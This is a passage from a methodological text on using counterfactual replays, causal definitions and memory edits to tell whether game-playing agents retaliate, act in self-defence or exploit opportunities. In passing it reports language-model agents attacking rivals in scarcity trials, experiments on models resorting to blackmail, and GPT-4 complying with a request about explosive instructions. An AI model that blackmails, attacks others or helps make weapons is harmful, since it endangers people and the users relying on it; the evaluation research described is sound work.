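If the co-player acts freely, it may attack at step 41 instead of step 40. Suppose it attacks later in 40 of the 100 edited replays, and the focal agent fires in 24 of those and in only 6 of the other 60. The total is the same 30, but it greatly overstates how often the agent fires unprovoked, because most of its shots followed another attack.

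The 6 in 60 figure is only a rough guide to how the agent behaves when nobody attacks it. The co-player may attack later for reasons that also make the focal agent fire, such as a shortage of apples. A better estimate comes from another set of replays, in which the program replaces each of the co-player's attacks with standing still and leaves its other actions alone. The original edited replays still show what would have changed if the co-player had not attacked at step 40 and had then carried on as usual.

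Repeating the log avoids new attacks but can produce a game that makes no sense. In this example, unlike in Gathering, one hit puts an agent out of play, so after the hit at step 40 the co-player may have walked through the square where the focal agent had stood. In the edited replay the focal agent is still there, and the co-player runs into it when it repeats its logged moves. Any later attack in the log also happens again, even if the co-player no longer has a reason for it.

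Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss an example of how badly this can mislead. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin, who adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in, then does so, and the victim survives. If a researcher removes the antidote but replays the assassin's logged action, the victim dies, so the antidote seems to have saved a life. If the assassin can respond to the change, the assassin adds no poison and the victim is never in danger. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that correcting for this and a related flaw changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method.

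Acting freely is therefore the better rule for horizons longer than a few steps. The same rule must apply to the unedited replays, or the comparison will mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the rule.

### Two attacks, each enough alone

In Gathering, a player stays in the game after one hit, so a second can follow soon after. Suppose one focal agent responds to any hit, and another responds only to being put out of play, which takes two hits. The researcher removes each hit separately and then both together, and blocks the co-player from adding new ones. The table gives the number of replays with harm, out of 100.

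| Replay | Agent that responds to any hit | Agent that responds only to removal from play |
|---|---|---|
| Both hits left in | 60 | 60 |
| Only the first hit removed | 60 | 10 |
| Only the second hit removed | 60 | 10 |
| Both hits removed | 10 | 10 |

The harm rate of the agent that responds to any hit drops by 50 points when both hits are removed, but removing one at a time would suggest that it doesn't retaliate at all. For the other agent, each hit seems to account for the full 50 points, so the two effects would add up to 100. *Bridge Evidence* is open to the first error because it deletes one document at a time. If two documents both contain the name the agent needs, deleting either may change nothing, and both will look useless.

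Philosophers call the case of two sufficient causes overdetermination. *Causes and Explanations* illustrates it with two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. In one version either match would burn the forest down, and in the other it takes both. The paper counts each match as a cause in both versions, because its definition allows one match to be tested while the other is unlit. A later definition, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), fixes other events only at their actual values. Under this definition, as *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) explains, when either event is enough for a fire, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. Each is only part of a cause, though people often call such a part a cause in everyday language.

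The definitions differ on which hit counts as a cause, but the choice of definition doesn't change the outcome of any replay. A researcher who reports all four rates lets readers apply whichever definition they prefer.

A single score for each hit would lose this information. Shah divides the effect among steps with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each step adds over all the orders in which the steps could be put back. In a test where the failure needed two steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of about 0.91, which is fair. But in the table, the Shapley value of each hit is 25 points for both agents, although one agent responds to any hit and the other needs two.

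Each additional attack doubles the number of combinations that could be removed, so testing them all for ten attacks would take 1,024 sets of replays. Starting by removing all the co-player's attacks within the horizon usually needs fewer. If the harm rate falls, the researcher can remove the attacks one at a time to see whether one of them accounts for the fall. If no single removal changes the rate, the next step is to remove pairs or larger groups. Single removals are enough when attacks are far apart and the question concerns only one of them, with the others left in place.

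Sometimes one attack prevents another from taking effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) calls this preemption and uses it as a standard test case alongside overdetermination. In the example from *Causes and Explanations*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

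If the apple game had two co-players, they might fire in quick succession. The first shot would put the focal agent out of play, and the second would pass through an empty square. If the researcher removes only the first shot, the second one lands and the focal agent may still retaliate, so the first shot seems to have made no difference. The researcher can find its effect by removing it and also making the second shot miss, as it did in the log. Recording whom the focal agent harms also helps, because an agent that hits back at whoever hit it will fire at the second co-player instead of the first, and a count of all harmful acts would not show that change.

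### Harm that comes sooner

Suppose the focal agent is already on its way to attack the co-player when the co-player hits it. Within 20 steps of the hit, the focal agent harms the co-player in 70 of 100 unedited replays, compared with 20 of 100 replays with the hit removed. Within 60 steps, it does so in 90 of 100 replays of each kind. The harm therefore looks strongly provoked over a 20-step horizon but not at all provoked over a 60-step one.

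*Causes and Explanations* discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain there would have been no June fire, but Bennett finds it unacceptable to say that delaying a fire causes one. According to the paper, the rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, but did not cause there to be a fire. Similarly, the hit caused the focal agent to attack early, but did not cause there to be an attack.

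For this reason it is better to record when the focal agent first does harm and to report the harm rate at several horizons. The attack mainly brought harm forward if the gap between edited and unedited replays closes as the horizon grows, but it caused harm that would not otherwise have happened if the gap stays open until the end of the episode. The total number of shots is also worth reporting, since an agent that starts firing earlier may fire more often.

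### Harm that an attack prevents

When an attack usually prevents harm, the difference in harm rates is negative, so the prevention is easy to see. It is harder to see when the same attack provokes harm in some cases and prevents it in others.

A zero difference in harm between replays with and without the hit does not show that a particular shot was unprovoked. Suppose the focal agent would fire in 40 of 100 cases without a hit. The hit stops it from firing in 20 of these but makes it fire in 20 others, so harm occurs in 40 of 100 replays either way. Of the 40 shots that follow a hit, 20 would not have happened without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 50%, the same as in the example with 60 and 30 if hits never prevent a shot.

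The assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity rules this out. Epidemiologists know it as "no prevention", meaning that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease. It is often reasonable for a poison, but risky for a hit that can make an agent retreat.

Looking at each saved state separately can reveal some of the cancellation. For example, the hit may raise the harm rate by 30 points when the focal agent is beside an apple and lower it by 30 points when the agent is in the open, which an average over both kinds of position would hide. Effects can also cancel when a researcher removes several attacks together, because one may have provoked harm while another prevented it. If removing them together changes nothing, it is worth removing a few individually before concluding that none mattered.

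## Retaliation, self-defence and changed opportunity

An attack changes the state of the game as well as what the focal agent knows about its attacker. It can put the focal agent out of play, move it to another part of the map, make it lose apples, or bring the attacker within its range. Any of these can change how often the focal agent does harm, even if it ignores who attacked it.

Suppose the focal agent fires at 75% of the players it meets, whatever they have done. The hit at step 40 sends it back to a starting point beside the co-player's apples. It then meets the co-player in 80 of 100 unedited replays and fires in 60. With the hit removed, it stays at the far end of the orchard, meets the co-player in 40 of 100 replays and fires in 30. The firing rates are the same as in the earlier example, and the effect is 30 points even though this agent does not retaliate. The harm still counts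 as provoked, but only because the hit gave the agent more opportunities to fire.

Counting shots per meeting would reveal this, since 60 out of 80 and 30 out of 40 are both 75%. But an agent that hunts down whoever hit it will also meet the co-player more often after a hit, and dividing by the number of meetings would hide that pursuit. Controlling the opportunity directly is safer. The researcher removes the co-player's shot but has the game put the focal agent out of play for the same time and send it to the same starting point. If the agent still fires in 60 replays, the move explains the whole effect. If it fires in only 30, the effect depends on the co-player having shot it.

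Losing resources can also lead an agent to do harm. In the scarcity trials of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, an attack killed the other agent and gave its energy to the attacker. Both Gemini models attacked in half their trials without any scripted provocation, while neither Claude model attacked. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. In a game where victims survive a theft, removing the theft would leave such an agent with more energy, and it might do less harm for that reason alone.

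### How much of the effect passes through later actions

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of an action into a part that comes through the agents' later actions and a part that comes through changes in the world. Its main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides it. In one episode the treatment fails, but it would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation.

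Some of that 82% may come from the drug itself, and some from the different decisions that the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards. The method separates the two by comparing three versions of the episode.

| Version | Action at step 10 | Later actions | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, Y | ventilation | as recorded | 0 |
| Edited, Y_edit | vasopressors | whatever the agents then choose | 0.82 |
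| Mixed, Y_mix | ventilation | copied from the edited version | 0.374 |

Writing E for the expected value given the recorded episode, the method defines three quantities:

- The total counterfactual effect, TCFE = E[Y_edit] − Y, is the full difference that the edit makes. Here it is 0.82.
- The total agent-specific effect, ASE = E[Y_mix] − Y, is the difference that the agents' later actions make when the action at step 10 stays as it was. Here it is 0.374.
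- The reverse state-specific effect, rSSE = E[Y_mix] − E[Y_edit], starts from the edited version. It is the change in the outcome when the direct effect of the edit on the world disappears but the later actions stay the same. Here it is 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446.

Subtracting the third quantity from the second cancels E[Y_mix] and leaves the first:

TCFE = ASE − rSSE

In the example, the effect is 0.82. Of this, 0.374 (45.6%) passes through what the clinician and the AI would have done differently, and 0.446 (54.4%) through the patient's condition. These figures depend on an assumption about how random draws produce outcomes.

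The second part can also be measured from the recorded episode, by changing the action and holding all later actions as logged, but then it and the agent-specific effect need not add up to the total. In a gridworld test, Triantafyllou and colleagues had an agent carry coloured objects across coloured squares, with a smaller penalty for crossing if the colours matched. The penalty depends on the object and the route together, so adding the effects of changing each one separately does not give the effect of changing both.

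The method can also divide the agents' share among them. In the sepsis example, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame, which leaves 26.5% for the part of the effect that passed through the AI. In the apple game, the same step could separate the change in the focal agent's behaviour after a hit from the change in the co-player's.

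*Agent-Specific Effects*, an earlier paper by the same group (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), takes a later state of the world as the outcome. Using "the focal agent fires" instead would reveal nothing, because the mixed version copies the agents' later actions, including the shots, so the whole effect would pass through actions by construction. "The co-player has been out of play at least once by step 80" would work as an outcome.

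A large share for later actions is not evidence of retaliation, even with a suitable outcome. In this model, each agent's policy depends only on the current state, with no separate memory. The agent that fires at 75% of the players it meets also acts differently after a hit, because it is in a different place and meets different players. Its extra shots count as an effect through actions, just as revenge would. The split therefore shows whether the effect depended on anyone acting differently, but not whether they did so because the world had changed or because they remembered the attack. Distinguishing these two causes requires an experiment that combines each version of the world with each version of the agent's memory.

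### Four kinds of harm that pass the removal test

Retaliation here means harming an attacker because it attacked. At least three other kinds of harm also become less common when a researcher removes the attack.

| Kind of harm | Example in the apple game | Further edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | The agent fires at the player that hit it | Another player fires the shot | The harm moves to the new attacker |
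| Self-defence | The agent fires to stop a co-player that is still shooting | Disarm the co-player after its first shot | The harm falls |
| Opportunism | The agent fires because the co-player came close to shoot and is now an easy target | Bring the co-player equally close without a shot | The harm stays high |
| Displaced harm | The agent is hit and fires at a bystander | Another player fires the shot | The harm stays on the same bystander |

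Psychologists have tested for self-defence in people by disarming the opponent. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, gave each player 150 coins and 60 seconds to decide whether to press a red button. A player who pressed it first lost 10 coins, and the opponent lost 100. When both players had a button, 57% pressed it, compared with 32% when the opponent had none. An earlier study with the same design found rates of 50% and 4%. In both studies, fear of attack seems to explain much of the harm, but the amount that remained without it differed.

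*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* explains that spite would also lead a player to press the button. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second game that added a blue button, which cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack. When both players could attack, 46% chose the blue button and only 13% the red one, so most of those who wanted protection chose the less harmful way to get it. Nobody in these games had been attacked yet, so the results concern fear of a first strike rather than the response to one. Still, a replay could either remove the co-player's ability to attack or give the focal agent a harmless way to protect itself.

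The focal agent must be able to see that the co-player is disarmed. If the researcher only blocks the co-player's shots in the code, a trained gridworld agent still sees an opponent that looks as dangerous as before. If the researcher instead turns the co-player around, the focal agent can see that the beam points away from it. An agent that fires in self-defence should then fire less, while an opportunist should fire more because the co-player is an easier target.

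How long the co-player stays disarmed also matters. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) uses a definition in which the punisher accepts a loss now and benefits later because the target behaves better. An agent that punishes for this reason might fire at a co-player that can't shoot for ten steps, but it would gain nothing by firing at one that can't shoot for the rest of the episode, unless other players are watching. If an agent fires at a co-player that is disarmed for the rest of the episode, and nobody is watching, it is not protecting itself from present or future attacks.

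Besides bringing the co-player close without a shot, the researcher can test for opportunism by penalising the counter-attack. Raihani and Bshary point out that in most laboratory games punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by less than the target's, so it also improves the punisher's relative position. In the apple game, a shot takes one step and can remove a rival for much longer. If firing set the focal agent back as much as the co-player, the focal agent would no longer gain an advantage over the co-player, though an agent bent on retaliation might still fire. The result is only suggestive, because a retaliating agent may also stop when the penalty rises.

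For a language-model agent, the researcher can state in the rules what the agent loses by firing. A trained network usually doesn't observe its reward during a replay, so deducting points for each shot wouldn't change its behaviour. The loss has to be visible in the game, such as a ripe apple that another player will take if the focal agent stops to fire.

Agents can behave very differently when an action requires them to give something up. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had language-model agents divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Among the twelve models with a clear bias, the group label alone produced a median gap of about 6 points when the agents could keep nothing for themselves, but the gap fell to about 2 when they could keep points.

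**Retaliation.** An agent that retaliates must be responding to the attack itself, and not only to the loss it caused. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) describes an online game that tested this in people by varying how much the thief had relative to the victim. One player had 70 cents and the other had 10, 30 or 70. The second player could take 20 cents from the first, who could then pay 10 cents to reduce the second's income by 30. Theft always left the victim with 50 cents, but it led to more punishment only when the thief had started with 70 cents and so finished ahead, with 90.

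Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that people punish inequality rather than loss. However, they had only about 47 potential punishers in each of six conditions (280 in total), so they could have missed a modest response to loss. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Participants did not reliably punish inequality that arose without a cost to anyone, and they responded mainly to costs the other player inflicted. Chimpanzees also seem to respond more to theft than to inequality. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, found that captive chimpanzees knocked food away from another chimpanzee that had stolen theirs, but not from one that was merely better off.

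A replay can separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the attack in the same agent at the same moment. In one edit, the focal agent loses its apples by accident instead of by theft. In another, the theft still happens, but the game gives the apples back. If the agent does harm after the theft even with its apples returned, and does no extra harm after the accident, it is responding to the theft rather than to the loss. For language-model agents, replacing what was lost may not be enough. Chen found that after members of an agent's own group had betrayed it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired relations better than restitution did. The comparison is fairly weak, because Chen tested each remedy in a different set of simulated societies.

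**Displaced harm.** In what psychologists call displaced aggression, someone who has been provoked harms an innocent person instead of the provoker. According to *The Effect of Bystander Features on Displaced Aggression in Provocative Situations*, this can happen when the provoker is too powerful to confront. In the apple game, the attacker might be out of reach. Such harm is both provoked and a first strike against the innocent person.

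A researcher can test whether the agent directs its harm at the attacker by changing who attacks. Suppose the focal agent hits each of two co-players, A and B, in 10 of 100 replays when nobody attacks. When A attacks, it hits A in 50 replays and B in 10. If the figures swap when B attacks instead, the agent is targeting the attacker. If they stay the same, it is responding to B's attack by hitting A, perhaps because A is nearer. The test works best from a state in which both co-players already have a clear shot at the agent, since moving one into position to attack would also change who is within range.

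Chen used a similar design with language-model agents and wrote several alternative continuations of each agent's real history. In one test, a member of the agent's group was disgraced. The agents gave that member fewer points but treated the rest of the group as before. Giving someone fewer points is much milder than attacking them, but the result suggests that these agents can confine punishment to the offender.

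### From dependence to retaliation

A researcher who moves from "the harm depends on the attack" to "the agent retaliates" is relying on four premises:

1. The agent does less harm when the attack is removed. All four kinds of harm satisfy this.
2. It does less harm because nobody has attacked it, rather than because its position, its resources or its targets are different. This is false of the opportunist, and of an agent that attacks because it is hungry.
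3. It aims the harm at the player that attacked it. This is false of displaced harm.
4. It would still do the harm if the attacker posed no immediate threat. This is false of self-defence.

The removal test supports only the first premise. Testing the others requires the further edits, and an agent may satisfy those premises in some situations but not others. Its motives can also be mixed, so disarming the attacker may reduce the harm without ending it. In that case, reporting how much each edit reduces the harm is better than choosing one label for the agent.

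*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a general way to design such edits. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to prefer its action were the outcome certain to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow regardless. A researcher can apply this without knowing an agent's goals by guaranteeing the outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the right, so it had not been running to get the coin.

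To test why the focal agent fired at step 55, the researcher could guarantee its safety, guarantee it a supply of apples, or impose on the co-player the loss that a hit would have caused. If the agent then doesn't fire, the guaranteed outcome was probably a reason for the shot. If it still fires, it may have had another sufficient reason, so the researcher should also try the guarantees together.

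A change in behaviour can mislead too. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate instructions for making an explosive, and it complied. It refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. GPT-4 likely refused because the added sentence made the danger more obvious, but the test, taken literally, implies that it had originally intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Similarly, an edit that makes the focal agent safe may change its behaviour for a reason unrelated to its safety.

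### Whether an evaluator needs the motive

Someone deciding whether to release the agent could reasonably ignore its motive if the agent will stay in the game where the researcher tested it and the operator's only decision is whether to prevent attacks. If the agent does harm in 60 of 100 cases after an attack and in 30 without one, an operator who prevents such attacks can expect to halve the harm in those cases, whether the agent was taking revenge or taking advantage of an opening.

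Retaliation, self-defence and changed opportunity are easier to distinguish when the replay changes other conditions too. If players are no longer sent back to a starting point after a hit, being hit may have no effect on an agent that fires at 75% of the players it meets, while a retaliating agent still fires back. Taking away the co-players' weapons after a fight would reduce harm done in self-defence but not revenge. Keeping an attacker and its victim apart would help against retaliation, but a victim that attacks others instead would still endanger everyone else.

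The evaluator can predict these differences without determining what the agent wants. Disarming the attacker, replacing it or returning the stolen apples all show what else the harm depends on, and the evaluator measures each result the same way as a removal. Every study should include the control for changed opportunity, because almost any attack moves the focal agent, makes it lose something or changes who is nearby. The other edits are worth running when the agent will meet the conditions they test. For example, an evaluator can skip replacing the attacker if the agent will only face one opponent, but not if it will work among bystanders.

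## Agents that remember the attack

An agent that fires at step 55 because of a hit at step 40 needs some trace of the hit, in its memory or in the game state. A replay that starts before the attack removes the trace from both. But sometimes the researcher only has a state saved after the attack, or wants to edit the world and the memory separately. Part of the trace can then survive the edit, and the agent may retaliate for an attack that the researcher thinks is gone.

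### How a hidden state carries the hit forward

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers called its hidden state. Each new hidden state depends on the previous one and the latest observation, so a hit observed at step 40 changes the hidden state at step 40, which changes the one at step 41, and so on. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the hidden state as an accumulation of the agent's entire history, and warns that unfamiliar observations could damage it permanently unless it is reset regularly.

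In a toy network, the hidden state is a single number. A hit sets it to 1, each later step multiplies it by 0.95, and the agent is more likely to fire when the number is high. At the end of step 54, 14 steps after the hit, the number is 0.95^14, or about 0.49. If the researcher's only saved state is from that moment, they can move the focal agent to where it would have been without the hit, return the apples it lost, and undo the hit's other effects on the map, but the number will still be 0.49. If the agent then fires, the researcher may wrongly conclude that it would have done so unprovoked.

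In a trained network, the trace usually spreads over many numbers, so nobody can find it just by looking. A researcher can look for it with a read-out, a simple formula fitted to predict some fact from the stored numbers. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that carries a fixed-size summary of its past and rewrites it every 32 steps. In one task, the agent sees 104 cards from four categories and must keep count of each category. A read-out recovered the counts from the summary almost perfectly. A researcher could fit a similar formula to tell hidden states with a recent hit from those without one, and use it to check an edit. But Wang and colleagues note that a good read-out does not prove the agent uses the information, only that it is present.

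### Text, notes and cached results

A language-model agent keeps much of its memory as text. At step 55, the 15-step history of a player in *OpenSocialJax* still includes a hit at step 40. One step later the hit has dropped out of the history, but a note such as "the red player attacks people" may remain. If an agent condenses old text into summaries, those can also preserve the attack. A replay that removes the attack must therefore delete the line that records the hit and any later notes, plans and reasoning that the agent wrote because of it.

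Deleted text can also leave a trace in the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. Each word's entry in the cache depends on all the words before it, so a deleted passage still influences the entries for everything after it, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *KVEraser*. They found that removing only the passage's own entries can fail completely, and they cite earlier evaluations in which telling the model to forget the passage was unreliable. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) cites similar tests, in which later entries still contained conclusions from a passage after researchers had edited the passage's own entries.

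The exact solution is to make the model process all the later text again without the passage. Li and colleagues trained a faster approximation that came close to matching this, but in a test of provocation, certainty is worth the extra computing time. *Memory as a cache* (2026) proposes a different kind of model, which stores its context in separate blocks. Deleting a block leaves the model in exactly the state it would be in if it had never read that block. None of these methods removes sentences that the agent wrote later because of the attack.

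The content of the text can greatly affect how an agent behaves. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven older open models play four repeated games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more of the past. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see the last two rounds and 20.6% when it could see the last 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that the record of one retaliation stays in a long prompt for many rounds and makes further retaliation more likely. When they replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation, without changing the prompt's length, much of the cooperation returned.

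Invented records do not always work as well. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports experiments that edited language models' reasoning in scenarios where the models could resort to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model changed the blackmail rate very little, and the models often ignored or quickly overwrote them. Sentences that the same model generated afresh at the point of the edit had much larger effects. If an agent still attacks after a researcher gives it a hand-written note about a peaceful game, it may have ignored the note. Notes that the agent itself wrote during a peaceful run are a better replacement.

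### Four ways to take the attack out of memory

The most reliable remedy is to rewind to step 39, remove the hit, and continue the run from there. The agent then forms its own memory of a peaceful game, and the memory fits the world because the same run produced both. However, this changes the world and the memory together. If the harm rate falls from 60% to 30%, the researcher can't tell how much of the fall comes from the agent's memory and how much from the changed world.

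To change only the agent's memory, the researcher can start from the hidden state at step 39, feed the logged observations through the network one at a time, and replace those that show the hit. Some networks, including the one Wang and colleagues built, also take the agent's last action and reward as inputs, so the researcher has to edit these too. The hard part is deciding what the agent should have seen next. In the log, it was out of play for 12 steps and then reappeared at a starting point. If the researcher edits only the moment of the hit, the rebuilt memory contains an unexplained gap and a jump across the map. If they fill the gap with peaceful observations, they also have to invent the agent's moves, and they can find out what those would have been only by actually running the agent from step 39.

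Resetting the hidden state to its starting value, often zero, erases the agent's memory of the hit, along with everything else it had learned about the game, such as where the apples are. Wang and colleagues cleared their agent's summary each time it was due to carry over, and compared this agent with one trained without a carried summary. On the card-counting task, the cleared agent performed much worse than the other because it had never learned to rely on recent observations alone.

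Wiping an agent's memory can itself make the agent less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, agents that could see no past rounds almost never cooperated in two of the games, and many cooperated most when they could see a few. If a researcher wiped such an agent's memory and it then attacked, the researcher would have learned little about whether its earlier attack was retaliation.

The researcher can instead copy in the hidden state from a peaceful run. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of transplant in a dark room where the agent must repeatedly find a hidden key and then a door. They replaced the agent's hidden state with one from an agent in another room, where the key was elsewhere. On its next attempt, the agent went first to where the key had been in the other room far more often than before. It then completed the task fewer times than an agent whose hidden state had been cleared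 once.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a similar experiment with written notes. Each run split into three continuations that were identical except for the memory files, which were intact, blank or from another task. On average, blank files cut the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and files from another task by 11.5.

A memory transplant changes the agent's behaviour, but it copies everything in the donor's memory. Using a peaceful run on another map would remove the agent's memory of the hit, but would also give it false beliefs about the apples. The donor run should therefore have the same map and players, and match the attacked run as closely as possible at the moment of the transplant.

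The researcher also needs a sham transplant, which removes the agent's own memory and puts it back. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot policies, one altered memory went through an installation routine, but the exact copy it was compared with did not. The comparison therefore could not separate the effect of the alteration from any effect of the routine.

### Memories that no game could have produced

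Replacing only the part of the hidden state that records the hit can create a combination of numbers that never occurs in play. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and all ordinary states lie within 1 of the centre. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are ordinary, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

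Grant and colleagues found that common methods of editing a network's internal numbers often produce states that don't occur in normal use. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later parts of the network. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, and can even produce the behaviour the researcher expected. An agent that stops firing after a partial edit may have lost its memory of the hit, or the edit may have disrupted it in some other way.

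The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a check for unusual states. It records the average of ordinary states and how they vary, then flags an edited state more than 2 units from the average, with distance scaled by that variation. This limit is too low for a long hidden state. If a state has 256 numbers that vary in a bell-shaped pattern, an ordinary state is typically about 16 (the square root of 256) units from the average. A limit set from a sample of real games would be better.

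Even this check misses a memory that is ordinary by itself but does not fit the world the agent is in. For example, a memory transplanted from another map would pass, although the agent could never have formed it on this one.

### Crossing the world with the memory

To separate the effects of the world and the memory, the researcher can run the game twice from the saved state at step 39, once with the hit and once without. Both runs stop at the end of step 54, before the focal agent has fired in either. Each supplies a world and a memory for the focal agent, which gives four combinations. The co-player's own memory stays with its world. The researcher continues from each combination many times and records how often the focal agent fires at the co-player by step 80. The rates might look like this:

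| | Memory of the attack | Peaceful memory | Effect of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| World after the attack | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Peaceful world | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Effect of the world | 0.15 | 0.10 | |

The total effect of the hit is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Remembering the hit raises the harm rate by 0.20 in the attacked world and by 0.15 in the peaceful one, or 0.175 on average. The changes in the world raise it by 0.15 if the agent remembers the hit and by 0.10 if it does not, or 0.125 on average. The difference between the two memory effects is called the interaction:

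(0.60 − 0.40) − (0.45 − 0.30) = 0.05

The total is then the effect of the world alone, plus the effect of the memory alone, plus the interaction: 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30. The interaction might be positive because the hit also brought the agent close to its attacker, which makes it easier to retaliate. With 100 replays of each combination, the interaction's margin of error would be about 0.19, so an interaction of 0.05 would be hard to detect.

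An operator could use these figures to decide what to do after a fight. Replacing the agent's memory with a peaceful one would cut the harm rate from 0.60 to 0.40, while undoing the physical consequences would cut it to 0.45. The agent in the previous section that fires at 75% of the players it meets would have a harm rate of 0.60 in the attacked world and 0.30 in the peaceful one, whatever it remembered.

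Two of the four combinations put a memory into a world that did not produce it. An agent with a peaceful memory in the attacked world remembers the far end of the orchard but suddenly sees a starting point. Confusion could therefore cause part of the fall to 0.40. As a partial check, the researcher can swap memories between two attacked runs and between two peaceful ones. If the rates stay near 0.60 and 0.30, swapping memories has little effect by itself.

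The two memories differ in more than the hit, because the attacked agent also spent 12 steps out of play. A third memory, from a run in which the game takes the agent out of play for 12 steps without a shot, would help distinguish the effect of the hit from the effect of the absence.

*Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* (2026) gives an example of changing only the memory. The study replayed 160 episodes to a point where a planning agent was stuck, then continued each from the same state and with the same random seeds, with and without a memory of the places the agent had visited. The memory steered the agent away from those places and made its odds of reaching the goal 2.8 times as high. Random changes to the agent's ranking of its plans lowered its success, even though they reordered the plans more often than the memory did.

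### When the world serves as the memory

Harm that depends on the world can still be a delayed response to the attack, because an agent can use its surroundings to store information. Déletang and colleagues show this in another T-shaped maze. The tile at the start is grass if the reward is on the left and sand if it is on the right. The agent sees only one square in each direction, so it can no longer see the tile when it has to turn. Agents with and without internal memory both choose the correct side in at least 97.7% of runs.

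The researchers suspected that an agent could manage without internal memory by moving to one side of the wide corridor and then following the nearest wall. To test this, they pushed each agent to the opposite wall before the turn. The agent with internal memory still reached the reward in 99.6% of runs. The agent without it reached the reward in only 10.7% of runs after a grass tile and 0.4% after a sand tile, because its position was its only record of the tile and the push changed it.

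An attack can leave a similar trace. A player in Gathering might have no internal memory, but turn towards whoever hits it and later fire at any player straight ahead. The direction it faces would be its only record of the attack. Resetting its hidden state would change nothing, so the whole effect would be attributed to the world under the crossed design.

A researcher can also test whether the direction an agent faces is its only record of an attack by turning it away from its attacker and changing nothing else. If the agent turns back and fires, it probably has another record of the attack. If it no longer fires at the attacker, the direction it was facing was probably the record.

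A language-model agent might post a warning about the co-player on a shared message board and reread it later. The post is part of the world, but it also works as the agent's memory. The researcher has to decide in advance whether the crossed design will treat the post as world or as memory, or else test it separately.

### Memory that changes an action without guiding it

The mismatch in the crossed design disappears if two different histories lead to the same present. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) built such pairs of histories for robots in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In the Put Back task, a robot lifts a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. When it has to choose, both trays are empty, and only its memory can show which is correct.

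The researchers produced both histories with the robot's normal movements and let it form its memory in the usual way. They brought both runs to the same situation and checked that all the policy's inputs except its memory, including images, joint positions and clocks, were identical. They ran the policy once with each memory, using the same random draws, and judged whether its movement headed for the correct tray for that memory.

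Before the audit, the policy, Mem-0, had completed all 20 ordinary trials of the task. In the audit, swapping the memory changed Mem-0's movement in all 64 pairs, but it chose the correct tray only 72.9% of the time. It was correct with both memories and under all three random seeds in just 20 pairs. Most errors came on one of the four targets, where it was correct 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% for each of the others.

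In another task, Swap, the robot has to exchange two identical blocks using a third tray. At a later decision, the memory changed the movement in all 24 pairs but never changed the choice of tray. The correct tray differed within each pair, so the policy was right exactly half the time. It had passed 19 of 20 ordinary trials of this task too.

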